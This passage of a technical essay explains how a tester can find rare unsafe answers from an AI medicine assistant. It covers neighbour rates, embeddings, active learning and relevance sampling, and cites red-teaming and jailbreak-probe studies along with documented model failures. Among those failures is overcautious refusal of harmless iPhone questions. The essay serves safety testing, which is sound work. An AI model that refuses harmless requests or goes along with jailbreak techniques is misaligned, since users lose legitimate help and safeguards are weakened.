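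The tester hasn't found all 100 failures, so she can only estimate these figures from the ones she has. Voorhees worked with collections that already had relevance labels, but the tester has to label the neighbours herself. With 12 known failures, she would read at most 60 answers, and fewer if some lists overlap. Counting unread answers as safe would make the neighbour rate too low.

Reading them herself is better than leaving them to the judge. Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of the safe answers that lie near a failure. Its labels would give a neighbour rate of about 44%, close to the true value. But about 41% of the isolated failures would have at least one neighbour wrongly flagged, so she would count about 12 isolated failures in the pool instead of 20.

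Tombros notes that none of the tests he reviews comes with a value that counts as good, so researchers can use them only to compare collections. The tester has a more practical standard, which is how many answers she must read to find each failure. At a neighbour rate of 42%, she reads about 2.4 neighbours per failure, compared with 2,000 answers when reading at random. Even at a rate of 5%, she would read only 20 per failure, a hundred times fewer than at random. She has to read more per failure after the first step, as the search uses up the failures around its starting points.

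The ratio alone can be misleading. In *Topic Is Not Agenda*, Yoo (2026) ran a modern version of the neighbour test on 1.6 million scientific papers with four embedding models. Citation links were used to sort the papers into fields and narrower research agendas. Between 45% and 52% of a paper's ten nearest neighbours were in the same field, but only 15–21% had the same agenda. The agenda figures were still 490 to 2,017 times the rate expected by chance, depending on the model and discipline, because two random papers share an agenda only 0.01–0.05% of the time. Yoo argues that the absolute share matters in practice, since about eight of every ten papers returned to a reader would have the wrong agenda. A tester hunting rare failures will put up with more irrelevant reading, and would consider two right ones in ten an excellent result.

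Yoo's baseline is close to the medicine pool's base rate, so the study shows that embeddings can pick out a property this rare. However, papers on the same agenda share a subject, so the study doesn't establish whether embeddings can pick out unsafe outputs in a similar way.

The tester won't know the base rate either, but she can put an upper limit on it. If she reads 2,000 random answers and finds no failures, she can be 95% confident that the base rate is below about 0.15%. With a neighbour rate of 42%, the ratio would then be at least 280. This check would use her whole budget, though, and she can decide whether to search from the neighbour rate alone.

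The number of neighbours examined also affects the neighbour rate. If a group has only 30 failures, each has at most 29 unsafe neighbours, so a tester who examines 50 neighbours per failure can't get a rate above 58%. It makes sense to examine about as many neighbours as she plans to read around each new failure.

She can use the same known failures to compare several embeddings, or to test whether to embed the response alone or together with its prompt. Similarity can also be measured without using text. *FailureScope* (2026) groups difficult test tasks partly by which of 18 language models fail on them, and reports that this pattern was more informative for organising failures than the wording of the tasks. The medicine tester could similarly put the same questions to several assistants, but running 200,000 questions through each would be expensive.

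### Duplicates, shared topics and shuffled labels

Near-duplicates can inflate the neighbour rate. If six people asked the medicine assistant almost the same question and got the same wrong answer, each copy would have the other five as its nearest neighbours. The neighbour rate would be 100% even if no other kind of failure were nearby, and the search would find the same mistake six times.

Yoo removed duplicates before measuring, for instance by merging the preprint and published versions of a paper. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* merges identical pairs of prompt and response, and discards a pair if its copies have conflicting safety labels. The medicine tester has to be careful about merging nearly identical answers, since they may differ in the dose. If she merged a safe answer with an unsafe one, she would remove the kind of neighbour that makes the search difficult. A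 sensible rule is to merge answers only if they answer the same question and recommend the same thing.

A high neighbour rate can also arise because nearby responses share a topic, and some topics attract more unsafe responses than others. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* finds that the prompt alone can strongly predict whether a response is unsafe in a full dataset, but is close to useless among prompts that have both safe and unsafe responses. If a shared topic explains the high rate, it still helps a search, but the tester could do as well by reading answers on that topic in random order.

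To tell the two apart, she can shuffle the "unsafe" labels at random, keeping every answer's embedding and list of neighbours the same, and calculate the neighbour rate again. Shuffling over the whole pool would give an average rate of about 0.05%, the base rate. Shuffling within a topic is more informative. Suppose all 50 failures in group A, and all their nearest neighbours, are in a cluster of 500 answers about children's doses. If she shuffled labels only within that cluster, each failure would have on average 5 × 49/499 = 0.49 unsafe neighbours, a rate of about 10%. The actual rate for group A is 60%, so similarity adds a good deal of information beyond the topic. A rate of 10% would still be 200 times the base rate, but it would mean that similarity added nothing within the cluster.

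Epidemiologists use almost the same procedure to test whether cases of a disease lie close together. *A comparison of spatial clustering and cluster detection techniques* (2007), which examines childhood leukaemia in Ohio, describes a method by Cuzick and Edwards. It counts the cases among each case's nearest neighbours and tests whether there are more than random labels would give. *Production-Type-Specific Spatial and Space–Time Clustering of High-Pathogenicity Avian Influenza Outbreaks* (2026) applies the method to poultry farms in South Korea. The researchers kept the farms where they were and reassigned the outbreaks at random 999 times, which accounts for farms already being bunched together. They also chose four neighbourhood sizes in advance, from 3 to 10. Trying several sizes and reporting only the strongest result makes false clusters more likely. The Ohio study corrects for this,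 in the simplest case by multiplying the smallest p-value (the probability of a result at least that strong under random labels) by the number of sizes tried.

When failures are rare, a few are enough to show that the labels aren't scattered at random, but not to predict how well the search will work. If the tester knows three failures and finds one more among their 15 neighbours, random labels would produce such a result less than 1% of the time. But one in 15 is compatible with a failure rate among neighbours of about 0.2% to 32%, and the range is wider if the three failures are close together. If all 15 were safe, the true rate could still be as high as 18%.

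### When similarity found the known failures

How she found her known failures can bias all of these estimates. Suppose she started from one failure in group A and found 40 others by reading the neighbours of each new one. She would estimate the neighbour rate at 60%, not 42%, and would see no isolated failures, because this kind of search is unlikely to reach them. Even if the search found all of groups A and B, the estimate would fall only to 210/400, or 52.5%, and she would still have no sign that a fifth of the failures are isolated.

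Part of the bias comes from counting the neighbour that led her to a failure. If she found Y by reading the neighbours of X, then X is unsafe and is probably one of Y's neighbours too. She can correct for this by counting only Y's other neighbours. This makes the estimate less biased for the groups she has found, but it still leaves out the failures the search missed.

A better estimate needs failures found without using similarity. A random sample of the pool would be ideal but would contain too few failures, so she could instead run the judge over the whole pool and read a random sample of the answers it flags. The more accurate of the two judges described earlier flags 290 answers, 90 of them failures. If she reads 100 of the flagged answers, she can expect about 31 failures, six of them isolated. Labelling five neighbours of each failure would add at most 155 answers, so the whole measurement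 would use about an eighth of her budget. It would also give her about 31 starting points for the search.

This sample is also biased, because it can contain only failures that the judge recognises. If the judge notices wrong doses more often than wrong claims about drug interactions, group A will be overrepresented and the neighbour rate will again be too high. Samples taken from user complaints or from the failures of last year's assistant would have different biases. She can record how she found each failure and calculate the neighbour rate separately for each source. If the rate is 60% for the failures she found by similarity and 35% for the ones the judge flagged, the 35% figure is the better guide to failures she has not yet found.

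## When similar outputs share unsafe properties and when they do not

The neighbour rate measures how often failures lie close together, but it doesn't explain why, and it depends on what the tester compares. Two answers can be similar because they respond to similar questions, use similar words, or fit the same description, such as "written in Spanish" or "uses a numbered list", or because a model processed them in similar ways. A failure may have many unsafe neighbours by one measure and none by another.

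### Four kinds of similarity

Testers can find people in similar situations by comparing prompts. If one parent got a dangerous answer about a toddler's fever, the tester can pick out other parents' questions before the assistant has answered them. But the prompt alone does not determine whether the answer is harmful. Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, put the same harmful questions to several models and scored the responses. The highest correlation between any two models' scores was 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match, so a harmful answer from one model only weakly predicts a harmful answer from another. Two versions of one assistant are probably more alike than these models, which came from different developers, but the result is a reason not to rely only on seeds from last year's version.

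Comparing responses captures what the model did, such as refusing or recommending a dose, but the words often don't show the harm. Kour and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.1 between their harm scores and those of a detector of hateful, abusive and profane language. An embedding captures much more than offensive words, but it still represents omissions poorly. An answer that leaves out a warning for people with liver disease may have almost the same embedding as a safe answer about a drug that needs no warning.

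A model's internal activations can reflect how it treats a prompt as well as what the prompt is about, so comparing them may group failures that seem unrelated to a reader. To record them, the tester needs access to the assistant's internals, which people outside the company usually lack. She could instead run the texts through an open model and compare its activations, but these would reflect how the open model reads the answers, not how the assistant wrote them.

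The remaining option is for a language model to describe each item in short phrases, such as "the question is in Chinese" or "the user asks for a list", and to compare the phrases. Murray, Qi and colleagues did this in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) because embeddings of whole prompts mixed up meaning and sentence structure. They collected ten phrases for each prompt and ten for each response, and embedded each phrase separately.

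Two prompts that both ask for numbered lists can then be grouped together even if they have nothing else in common. This approach needs a phrase that names the feature that matters, but the model writing the descriptions may leave it out.

### Failures with a common cause

Failures are most likely to cluster when they share a cause in training and the tester's measure of similarity captures what triggers them. Murray and colleagues propose one such cause, which they call chunky post-training. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, combines many chunks of data, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. A chunk can also contain accidental patterns. If most examples of a behaviour happen to share a phrasing, for instance, the model may learn to produce the behaviour whenever that phrasing appears.

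Their best evidence comes from Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. One dataset of about 11,000 prompts taught the model to push back against users. About 250 of these prompts asked when someone invented a thing they had not invented, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the training responses pointed out the mistake. After training, Tülu 3 also denied that people had invented things they really did invent. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he did not.

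To test whether the data caused this, the researchers trained models on different mixtures. Models denied fewer true inventions when the training data had fewer false-invention examples or also included examples confirming true inventions. Removing the rest of the dataset also lowered the denial rate, so the 250 false-invention examples weren't the only cause. These experiments did not include the full reinforcement learning stage that normally follows, which can strengthen or weaken such habits.

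A similarity search would easily find the invention failures because the questions share a form and a subject. Tülu 3 also refused all sorts of harmless questions about the iPhone 13, after training on data that contained several refusals to give technical details of that phone. Those failures would be even easier to find.

Other triggers depend on a prompt's style rather than its subject. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. The model learned to respond to formal language with code, even when nobody had asked for any. An embedding that groups prompts by subject would scatter these failures, but grouping prompts by the description "uses highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" would put them together. Murray and colleagues found the connection by retrieving the 1,000 descriptions of training responses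 closest to "provides extensive code examples". Of these, 831 belonged to responses whose prompts used formal, elaborate vocabulary.

Triggers can also combine. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, searched for categories of question that lead models to break rules of good character. A question about the future of technology was far more likely to get an answer about AI's supremacy if it was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. The researchers suspect that chunky post-training may be responsible. A tester who compared questions only by subject would find these failures mixed in with safe answers to the same question in other languages and formats.

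If a failure has a stable trigger, it should usually survive small changes to the prompt. Murray and colleagues took the 45 highest-scoring prompts from each of nine searches, rewrote each one 20 times without changing its substance, and sampled 100 responses to every version. Average failure rates were generally in the tens of percent, and rewriting lowered them only slightly. This gives some support to searching for new failures among prompts similar to ones that have already failed. However, the sample was favourable because the searches had already selected these prompts for failing badly. Many of the failures, such as unwanted code, were also more annoying than dangerous. Outsiders can't check the causes of failures in commercial models because they can't see the training data.

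The cause would affect how the medicine tester should search. If the assistant learned about painkillers mostly from leaflets for adults, group A has a common cause, and she can find that cause by comparing subjects. If it gave wrong doses mainly when users asked for a table, the failures would occur across hundreds of drugs, and she would find them faster by comparing formats.

### Failures that are close only inside the model

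Failures with unrelated meanings can share a cause, such as under-trained tokens. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a program called a tokenizer splits text into before a model processes it. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately and from a smaller dataset, so its vocabulary can include tokens that rarely or never appear in the model's training data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) identified "SolidGoldMagikarp", "DragonMagazine" and "externalToEVA" as examples in models of the time. A prompt containing one of these tokens can lead the model to write garbled or invented text.

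These strings are unrelated in meaning, but the model represents them with similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. A model has an input embedding for each token it can read and an output embedding for each token it can write, though some models use the same embeddings for both. Every training step pushes the output embeddings of tokens that never appear away from the average output in similar ways, so they end up pointing in roughly the same direction. The input embeddings of these tokens stay near their small starting values, or shrink towards zero if the training method steadily pulls them there.

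Tokens that a model fails to repeat are easy to find because they tend to have small input embeddings. Land and Bartolo tested the tokens of an open model, OLMo, with prompts designed to make it repeat each one. OLMo gave 191 of 49,575 tokens almost no chance of appearing, a base rate of 0.39%. Testing only the 993 tokens with the smallest input embeddings found 175 of these failures. That is a precision of 18%, about 46 times the base rate, and a recall of 92%.

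A comparison with another model supports their explanation. OLMo uses the tokenizer of an earlier model, GPT-NeoX, whose developers had trained the tokenizer and the model on the same dataset. The test confirmed only 10 of 993 suspicious tokens in GPT-NeoX.

Neither a text embedding nor a list of described features would have grouped these tokens. But Land and Bartolo knew what kind of cause they were looking for and that it would show up in the model's token embeddings. A tester with only a few strange outputs would first have to guess that the token embeddings were worth checking.

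### Failures that cut across subjects

Ordinary embeddings tend to group texts by subject even when the user wants something else. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) clustered 1,000 solutions to school maths problems, and an ordinary embedding grouped them by the problems' subjects, such as time, money or counting objects. They then tried an embedding that accepts instructions and told it to represent the style of reasoning, but it produced much the same groups.

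Jiang and colleagues instead used a sparse autoencoder, a program that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number, or feature, tends to correspond to a concept people can recognise, such as mentions of dogs. They ran every text through an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded the highest value each of about 65,000 features reached in that text. When they kept only the features related to reasoning, the maths solutions were grouped by how the writer explained the steps.

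They also compared how well the two approaches find texts that fit a written description, such as "the model explicitly admits it lacks information". They used six collections of 10,000 texts and scored each ranking by its average precision. At each text in the ranking that fits the description, one calculates the share of texts so far that fit. The score is the average of those shares. If only the 1st and 4th texts fit, the score is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.

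| Texts | Ordinary embedding | Sparse features | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts to chatbots | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chatbot responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| Mixed documents | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

To help the ordinary embedding, a language model first turned each description into 18 sample phrases to search with. Sparse features still did better on responses and on reasoning traces (the working a model writes out before it answers), but they did worse on prompts. Combining the two rankings gave the best result everywhere except on reasoning traces.

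The differences were much larger for single properties. On prompts that contain emojis, sparse features scored 0.480 and the ordinary embedding 0.066. On responses in which a model repeats itself in a loop, the scores were 0.532 and 0.129. Without the sample phrases, the ordinary embedding returned texts about models losing track of a conversation, whereas the sparse features returned texts that repeated themselves. The medicine tester could have the same trouble if she searched for "dangerous advice", because an ordinary embedding might return answers that discuss dangers, many of which would be sensible warnings.

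But the sparse features were much worse at finding some kinds of harmful text. They scored 0.063 on sexually explicit passages, against 0.436 for the ordinary embedding, and 0.176 on angry or hostile language, against 0.462. One possible reason is that Goodfire, the company that made the autoencoder, had removed many of its features for harmful content. Testers should check for this before using a ready-made autoencoder.

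The scores may not carry over to a search for rare failures. Jiang and colleagues started from written descriptions instead of labelled examples, and a language model decided which texts had each property. A property as rare as the failures in the medicine pool would appear in only about five of 10,000 texts. The results are a good reason to try both methods on known failures, but they don't predict how well either would do.

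### Context and small changes of wording

Kour and colleagues give an example in which the harm depends entirely on the question. A street address is harmless if the user wants a nearby restaurant but may be harmful if the user wants to know where a CEO lives. The two responses are identical, so any embedding of the response alone gives them a similarity of 1. Including the question helps but may not be enough, because the embedding could still mainly reflect that both exchanges are requests for directions.

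Context can also prevent a failure. Murray and colleagues placed other exchanges before the invention questions and found that Tülu 3 then denied fewer true inventions, even when the added exchanges were examples of denials. They suggest that the model had learned this habit for short, standalone questions. Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions that its Claude models receive before a conversation, also greatly reduced the failures the researchers found. If the tester builds her pool without the assistant's usual instructions, she may find a large cluster of failures that rarely occur in real use.

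Small changes in wording can determine whether a model makes an error. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from Anthropic, often rejected correct sums. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Murray and colleagues tested dozens of wordings of a question about another sum, 20 times each. The model answered no every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Can 2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?". The researchers saw no clear pattern in which wordings caused the error.

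Any ordinary embedding would place these questions very close together. A search could still do well here, because more than half of the versions got the answer "no" at least 85% of the time, so most neighbours of one failure would be failures too. But one safe neighbour is weak evidence about the others. A tester who happened to try "Can 2+5=7?" first might wrongly conclude that questions about simple sums were safe.

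Some methods assume that this kind of variation doesn't occur. In *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024) assume that every item belongs to the same class as its nearest neighbours, which is a strict form of the cluster hypothesis. They rate training examples for quality and correct ratings that disagree with those of similar examples. They concede that changing a few words can make a text wrong, but argue that their method can tolerate some exceptions because it averages over the whole dataset and its ratings also cover qualities other than correctness.

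Those arguments don't help someone looking for rare failures. Under the strict assumption, the medicine pool would have a neighbour rate of 100%, not 42%. A program that changed each output's label to match its neighbours' would probably mark all 20 isolated failures as safe. The tester can use disagreement between neighbours to decide which labels to check again, but she should not let a program change them.

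Ho asked several models, now fairly old, whether they would make statements such as "It's important to be kind to others", and predicted each answer from the model's answers to the most similar statements. The predictions correlated strongly with the real answers. To test how well less similar statements predict answers, Ho then excluded all statements with a similarity above 0.8 to the one being predicted, and the correlation fell by about 0.20.

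Ho then started every question with a short phrase inviting the model to play an extremist. The average similarity to the nearest unmodified question fell from about 0.9 to about 0.7, and for most models the old answers became poor predictors of the new ones. Some correlations were negative, meaning that models tended to give the opposite of their answers to the similar questions. The old answers still predicted the new ones for traits that the phrase hardly affected. The drop in similarity gave some warning that the old answers might no longer apply, whereas the change from "Is" to "Can" in the sums would give hardly any.

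Predictions improved again when Ho compared the modified questions with one another, using activations from the start of the model. Ho had also changed which stored answers to use, so the improvement doesn't establish that activations are the better measure. On the unmodified questions, activations predicted less well than text embeddings.

### Rare draws from ordinary prompts

A failure can also look isolated by chance. Tülu 3 sometimes answers a simple question with a piece of fiction, which Murray and colleagues trace to poor examples in its training data. It did so about 8% of the time on the prompts they show.

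Suppose the medicine assistant has a failure like this, and every similar question has the same 8% chance of an unsafe answer. The expected neighbour rate is then 8%. Because the pool contains only one answer to each question, the chance that all five nearest neighbours of a failure are safe is 0.92⁵, or 66%, so most of these failures would look isolated. If the tester ran each of the five neighbouring questions 20 more times, she could expect about eight unsafe answers in the 100 new responses, which would reveal the shared risk.

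A researcher can start by rerunning the prompt that produced the unsafe response. If its chance of failure is 8%, 50 more runs should produce about four failures. If the chance is one in 10,000, those runs have only about a 0.5% chance of producing any. Rerunning similar prompts would then be a waste of effort, because any risk they shared would be too small to show up in so few runs. The researcher could still look for similar unsafe responses elsewhere in the pool, since other prompts may produce the same kind of mistake more often.

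### A single step in a long transcript

How much the embedding of a 200-step transcript reflects one harmful step depends on how the program combines the steps into one list of numbers. If it averages them, a feature with a value of 1 on the harmful step and 0 on the other 199 has an average of 0.005, which is too small to have much effect on which transcripts count as neighbours. Ho averaged activations over all the tokens of a question and suspected that this was one reason the activations predicted worse than text embeddings, although the questions were only a sentence or two long.

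Jiang and colleagues instead took each feature's highest value, which would keep the 1 but also every false alarm. If the feature wrongly responds to 1% of harmless steps, the chance that it does so at least once in 200 harmless steps is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, so most safe transcripts would look like unsafe ones. Jiang and colleagues used only texts shorter than 2,048 tokens, so their results don't indicate how well the method would work on long transcripts.

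Labels for whole conversations cause a related problem. Kour and colleagues took some of their harmful questions from a collection of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model. It was unclear which turn had succeeded and how much it depended on earlier turns, so they kept only each person's opening message. This gave them clear items to compare but excluded harms that took more than one message to elicit.

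### Failures that need separate searches

Even when activations help to predict failures, a pattern learned from one kind of failure may not apply to another. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested five open models on prompts designed to defeat safety training using 35 known techniques. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict from the prompt alone whether an attempt would succeed. Half of the test attempts had succeeded, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two.

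But the probes had seen examples of every technique in training. When the researchers left one technique out of training and tested the probes on it, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The main exception was a model without safety training. The researchers conclude that different techniques succeed through different features of the prompt. So a medicine tester who learned to recognise group A from its activations would have little reason to expect the same pattern in group B.

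Kirch and colleagues also used probes to alter a model's activations and make it more or less likely to comply with harmful requests. More flexible probes produced larger and more reliable effects than linear ones, which multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. This suggests that no single direction in the activations separates the prompts that succeed from those that don't.

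This can make a search fail. Suppose, for example, that an adult's dose of an antibiotic is dangerous for a child, and a child's dose is dangerous for an adult because it leaves the infection untreated. Let the first number in an answer's embedding be −1 for a child and 1 for an adult, and the second be −1 for a child's dose and 1 for an adult's dose. The unsafe answers are at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the safe ones are at (−1, −1) and (1, 1).

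No straight line separates the unsafe answers from the safe ones. The two unsafe answers average to (0, 0), and so do the two safe ones. Rocchio's method moves the query towards the average failure and away from the average safe answer, so here it gives the tester no direction to search in. If she uses the two failures as separate queries, she will still find others of each kind. A classifier that can learn a more complicated boundary could cover both kinds at once, but only after she has found and labelled examples of each.

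## Choosing which outputs to review next

After labelling a few answers, the tester needs a rule for choosing which to read next. The simplest rule ranks the unread answers by their similarity to one query. Other rules estimate each unread answer's chance of being unsafe, and the most elaborate also depend on how many more answers she has time to read.

### Moving the query

Rocchio's method keeps a single query in the form of an embedding. After each batch of labels, the program calculates

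new query = a × old query + b × average failure − c × average safe answer

and ranks the unread answers by their cosine similarity to the new query. The averages cover the answers she has labelled so far, and the weights a, b and c set how much each part counts. Typical weights are 1, 0.8 and 0.1.

Suppose she starts from a written description with the embedding (5, 0). Among the first answers she reads, the failures average (3, 4) and the safe answers average (4, −3). The new query is

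(5, 0) + 0.8 × (3, 4) − 0.1 × (4, −3) = (7, 3.5)

Suppose two answers are still unread, one at (3, 4) and one at (4, −3). Their similarities to the old query were 0.60 and 0.80, so the answer at (4, −3), which resembles the safe answers, ranked first. Their similarities to the new query are 0.89 and 0.45, so the answer at (3, 4) now ranks first.

Safe answers usually get a small weight because they cover many subjects, so their average is a poor guide to what to avoid. Some systems ignore safe answers altogether. The tester might try a larger weight, since many of the safe answers she reads, such as correct doses for children, will closely resemble failures.

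A single query works poorly when the failures form separate groups. If group A lies near (5, 0) and group B near (0, 5), the average of one failure from each is about (2.5, 2.5), which has a similarity of only 0.71 to either group. A safe answer at (3, 4), perhaps about giving a child a painkiller with cough medicine, has a similarity of 0.99 to that average, so a query there would rank the safe answer above both groups.

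The tester can instead use several queries, as Ide suggested. She keeps one for each group and scores every unread answer by its highest similarity to any of them. An answer at (5, 0) then scores 1, and the one about cough medicine scores 0.8. She could add a query whenever she finds a failure that is far from all the existing queries. In the extreme case, she uses every failure as a query and reads the nearest neighbours of each. This can follow a group of any shape, but a single wrong label can lead her to read a whole neighbourhood of safe answers.

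### Retraining a classifier after every batch

Continuous active learning replaces the query with a classifier, which can learn which features separate failures from similar safe answers. Cormack and Grossman developed a version called AutoTAR for reviews that must find nearly all the relevant documents, as in a court case. They fixed all its settings in advance, so that success would not depend on the user's skill at tuning. Applied to the medicine pool, it would work as follows:

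1. Start the training set with one failure, real or synthetic, and set the batch size to 1.
2. Draw 100 unread answers at random and provisionally label them safe, without reading them.
3. Train a classifier on the training set and these 100 answers, then discard the provisional labels.
4. Read and label the unread answers with the highest scores, as many as the batch size allows.
5. Add them to the training set and increase the batch size by a tenth, rounded up.
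6. Repeat from step 2 until she has found enough failures.

The classifier was a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two sets of examples. Its inputs were weighted word counts, so the results below do not directly show how well the procedure works with embeddings.

The program treats the 100 random answers as non-failures because a classifier can't learn a boundary from failures alone. At the medicine pool's base rate, there is about a 5% chance that they include a failure. Any failure mislabelled this way affects only one round, since the program then draws a new sample. Cormack and Grossman also suspected that changing the sample helps the search reach different aspects of a topic. Drawing 1,000 documents instead of 100 seemed to make the results worse, but they tried no other sizes.

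Retraining after every label would let the program learn as fast as possible, but it would have to rescore the pool thousands of times. AutoTAR compromises by increasing the batch size gradually, from 1 to 11 documents in steps of one, and then to 13, 15, 17 and so on. If the tester read 2,000 answers this way, the program would train the classifier 38 times, half of them within the first 232 answers. Cormack and Grossman's earlier version used batches of 1,000, so it would have learned from her labels only once before she reached 2,000 answers.

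They first tried AutoTAR on four document requests from a mock legal case. The table gives the number of documents a reviewer had to read to find 75% of the relevant ones, not counting the effort of finding a seed.

| Subject of the request | Earlier version | AutoTAR, seed from a keyword search | AutoTAR, synthetic seed | AutoTAR, random relevant seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 3,400 | 2,400 | 2,200 | 2,400 |
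| Deals under an accounting standard | 9,100 | 8,300 | 8,300 | 8,000 |
| Financial forecasts | 4,800 | 3,800 | 4,100 | 4,300 |
| Fantasy football | 9,400 | 8,200 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

AutoTAR reduced the amount of reading by 9% to 35%, but this was measured on the requests its developers had used to develop it. A later test on 103 subjects in 804,401 Reuters news stories is more convincing. In that test, AutoTAR did at least as well as the earlier version for almost every subject and level of recall.

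Both versions generally beat methods that train a classifier first and search afterwards. On the news stories, Cormack and Grossman also compared AutoTAR with a classifier trained on 23,149 labelled stories. For the vast majority of subjects, the classifier found fewer relevant stories for the same amount of reading, even when they didn't count the reading needed to label its training stories.

In another test, though, AutoTAR failed to find the relevant documents on a few topics that had very few, while people who wrote their own queries found them. Those topics most resemble the medicine pool, so if the classifier stalls, the tester can try her own queries as well as a new seed.

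### Likely failures or uncertain ones

AutoTAR picks the documents most likely to be relevant. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, call this relevance sampling and compare it with uncertainty sampling, which picks the items whose estimated probability of relevance is closest to 50%. They point out that relevance sampling can select redundant examples and works less well as the classifier improves. Once the classifier recognises a group of positives, more examples from that group improve it little.

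They tested both methods on headlines from the Associated Press, using ten categories that each made up between 0.07% and 0.5% of 319,463 training headlines. Each run started with three positive examples and added four labels at a time until there were 999. They then measured how well the final classifier sorted new headlines, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

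Uncertainty sampling had a higher average score than relevance sampling in all ten categories. For headlines about Burma, which made up 0.16% of the training set, uncertainty sampling scored 0.65 and relevance sampling scored 0.20. The difference was smaller in the rarer categories.

The experiment did not find that relevance sampling works well when relevant documents are rare, although Cormack and Grossman cite this paper for that claim. It also measured the quality of the final classifier, whereas the medicine tester cares about how many failures she reads along the way. Lewis and Gale call relevance sampling a reasonable strategy for that purpose.

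The case for relevance sampling therefore comes mainly from her goal. If 20 answers each have an 80% chance of being unsafe and another 20 each have a 50% chance, she should find 16 failures in the first set and 10 in the second. Reading the second, more uncertain set is worthwhile only if what the classifier learns from it helps her find at least six more failures later.

Relevance sampling also teaches the classifier more when failures are rare, because many of the top-scoring outputs turn out to be negatives that help correct it. When failures are common, nearly all the top-scoring outputs may be failures, which leaves the classifier with few negative examples near the boundary. Early in a search, relevance sampling and uncertainty sampling may even choose the same output. If the highest estimated probability of failure in the pool is 30%, the output most likely to be a failure is also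 the one closest to 50%.

Cormack and Grossman's own comparisons are better evidence for the tester because they count the relevant documents a reviewer has found. One of the methods that AutoTAR usually beat was based on commercial systems that trained a classifier by uncertainty sampling and then used it to rank the collection. But that method also differed from AutoTAR in other ways, such as when training stopped.

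When failures form separate groups, uncertainty sampling can also miss whole groups. If the classifier has been trained on failures from group A only, its uncertain cases will mostly lie around the edge of group A, and it may confidently score everything in group B as safe. Reviewing more uncertain answers then refines the boundary around group A without reaching group B. Lesci and Vlachos (2024), in *AnchorAL*, describe this as a long-known problem called the "missed cluster effect". Relevance sampling can also miss group B, because the classifier gives that group's answers low scores.

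Their remedy resembles Ide's use of several queries. In each round, the program picks ten varied examples from each labelled class and retrieves the 50 unlabelled items nearest to each example. It keeps at most 1,000 of these and applies the usual selection rule to them. For the medicine pool, this would mean searching near ten failures and ten safe answers. The safe answers are useful because one of them may lie close to a group of failures that the tester has not found yet. In experiments on four text classification tasks, this method found the most examples of rare classes and often cut the program's selection time from hours to minutes.

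### Finding rare content in OpenAI's traffic

Before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI combined the two kinds of sampling to train a classifier that detects sexual, hateful, violent and other undesired content in text from its products (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*). Some of this content was about as rare as the failures in the medicine pool. Self-harm appeared in 0.04% of the sampled user prompts, and hateful threats in 0.017%.

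In each round, the current classifier scored a large random sample of the traffic. The program then chose texts for people to label. It chose some at random, some from those that scored above a threshold, and some from those whose classification was most uncertain. The random texts kept part of the training data representative of the traffic. To make the selection more varied, the program also reduced the weight of common kinds of text. If one kind was 100 times as common as another, it got only 10 times the weight.

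Markov and colleagues tested this mixture against purely random selection. Both versions began with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran for three rounds. In each round, the program scored 500,000 texts and selected about 2,000. Depending on the category, the mixture found undesired content 10 to 22 times as often as random selection did. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the mixture's selections (about 13 texts in 2,000), compared with 0.03% of the random ones (less than one in 2,000). Overall, about 40% of the mixture's selections were undesired in some way, compared with 3.4% of the random ones.

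The experiment shows that feedback can work on real traffic at rates close to the medicine pool's, at least for content that a classifier can learn to recognise from the text. It doesn't separate the effect of choosing high-scoring texts from that of choosing uncertain ones, or measure how much of the undesired content the search missed.

A classifier can also learn a misleading pattern from a selected training set. One such classifier tended to label the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were undesired. In a feedback search, this error would bring in more texts with the same phrase. If people read and label those texts, the safe ones should help to correct the classifier.

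### Making the most of a fixed budget

Unlike these rules, active search takes into account how many more answers the tester can read. Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, define the goal as finding as many positives as possible with a fixed number of labels. It can be worth labelling an answer to improve the classifier, but only if that leads to more positives.

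The greedy rule is to read whichever answer is most likely to be unsafe. AutoTAR is a batch version of this rule. Garnett and colleagues show that the greedy choice is always best for the last answer to be read, because no later choices can use what it reveals. Earlier in the search, the greedy choice can be a mistake.

Suppose the tester can read 20 more answers. The pool contains many isolated answers that each have a 50% chance of being unsafe, and reading one doesn't help predict whether the others are unsafe. Another answer, which has 19 close neighbours, has a 40% chance of being unsafe. If it is unsafe, each neighbour has a 90% chance of being unsafe too, but if it is safe, all the neighbours are safe.

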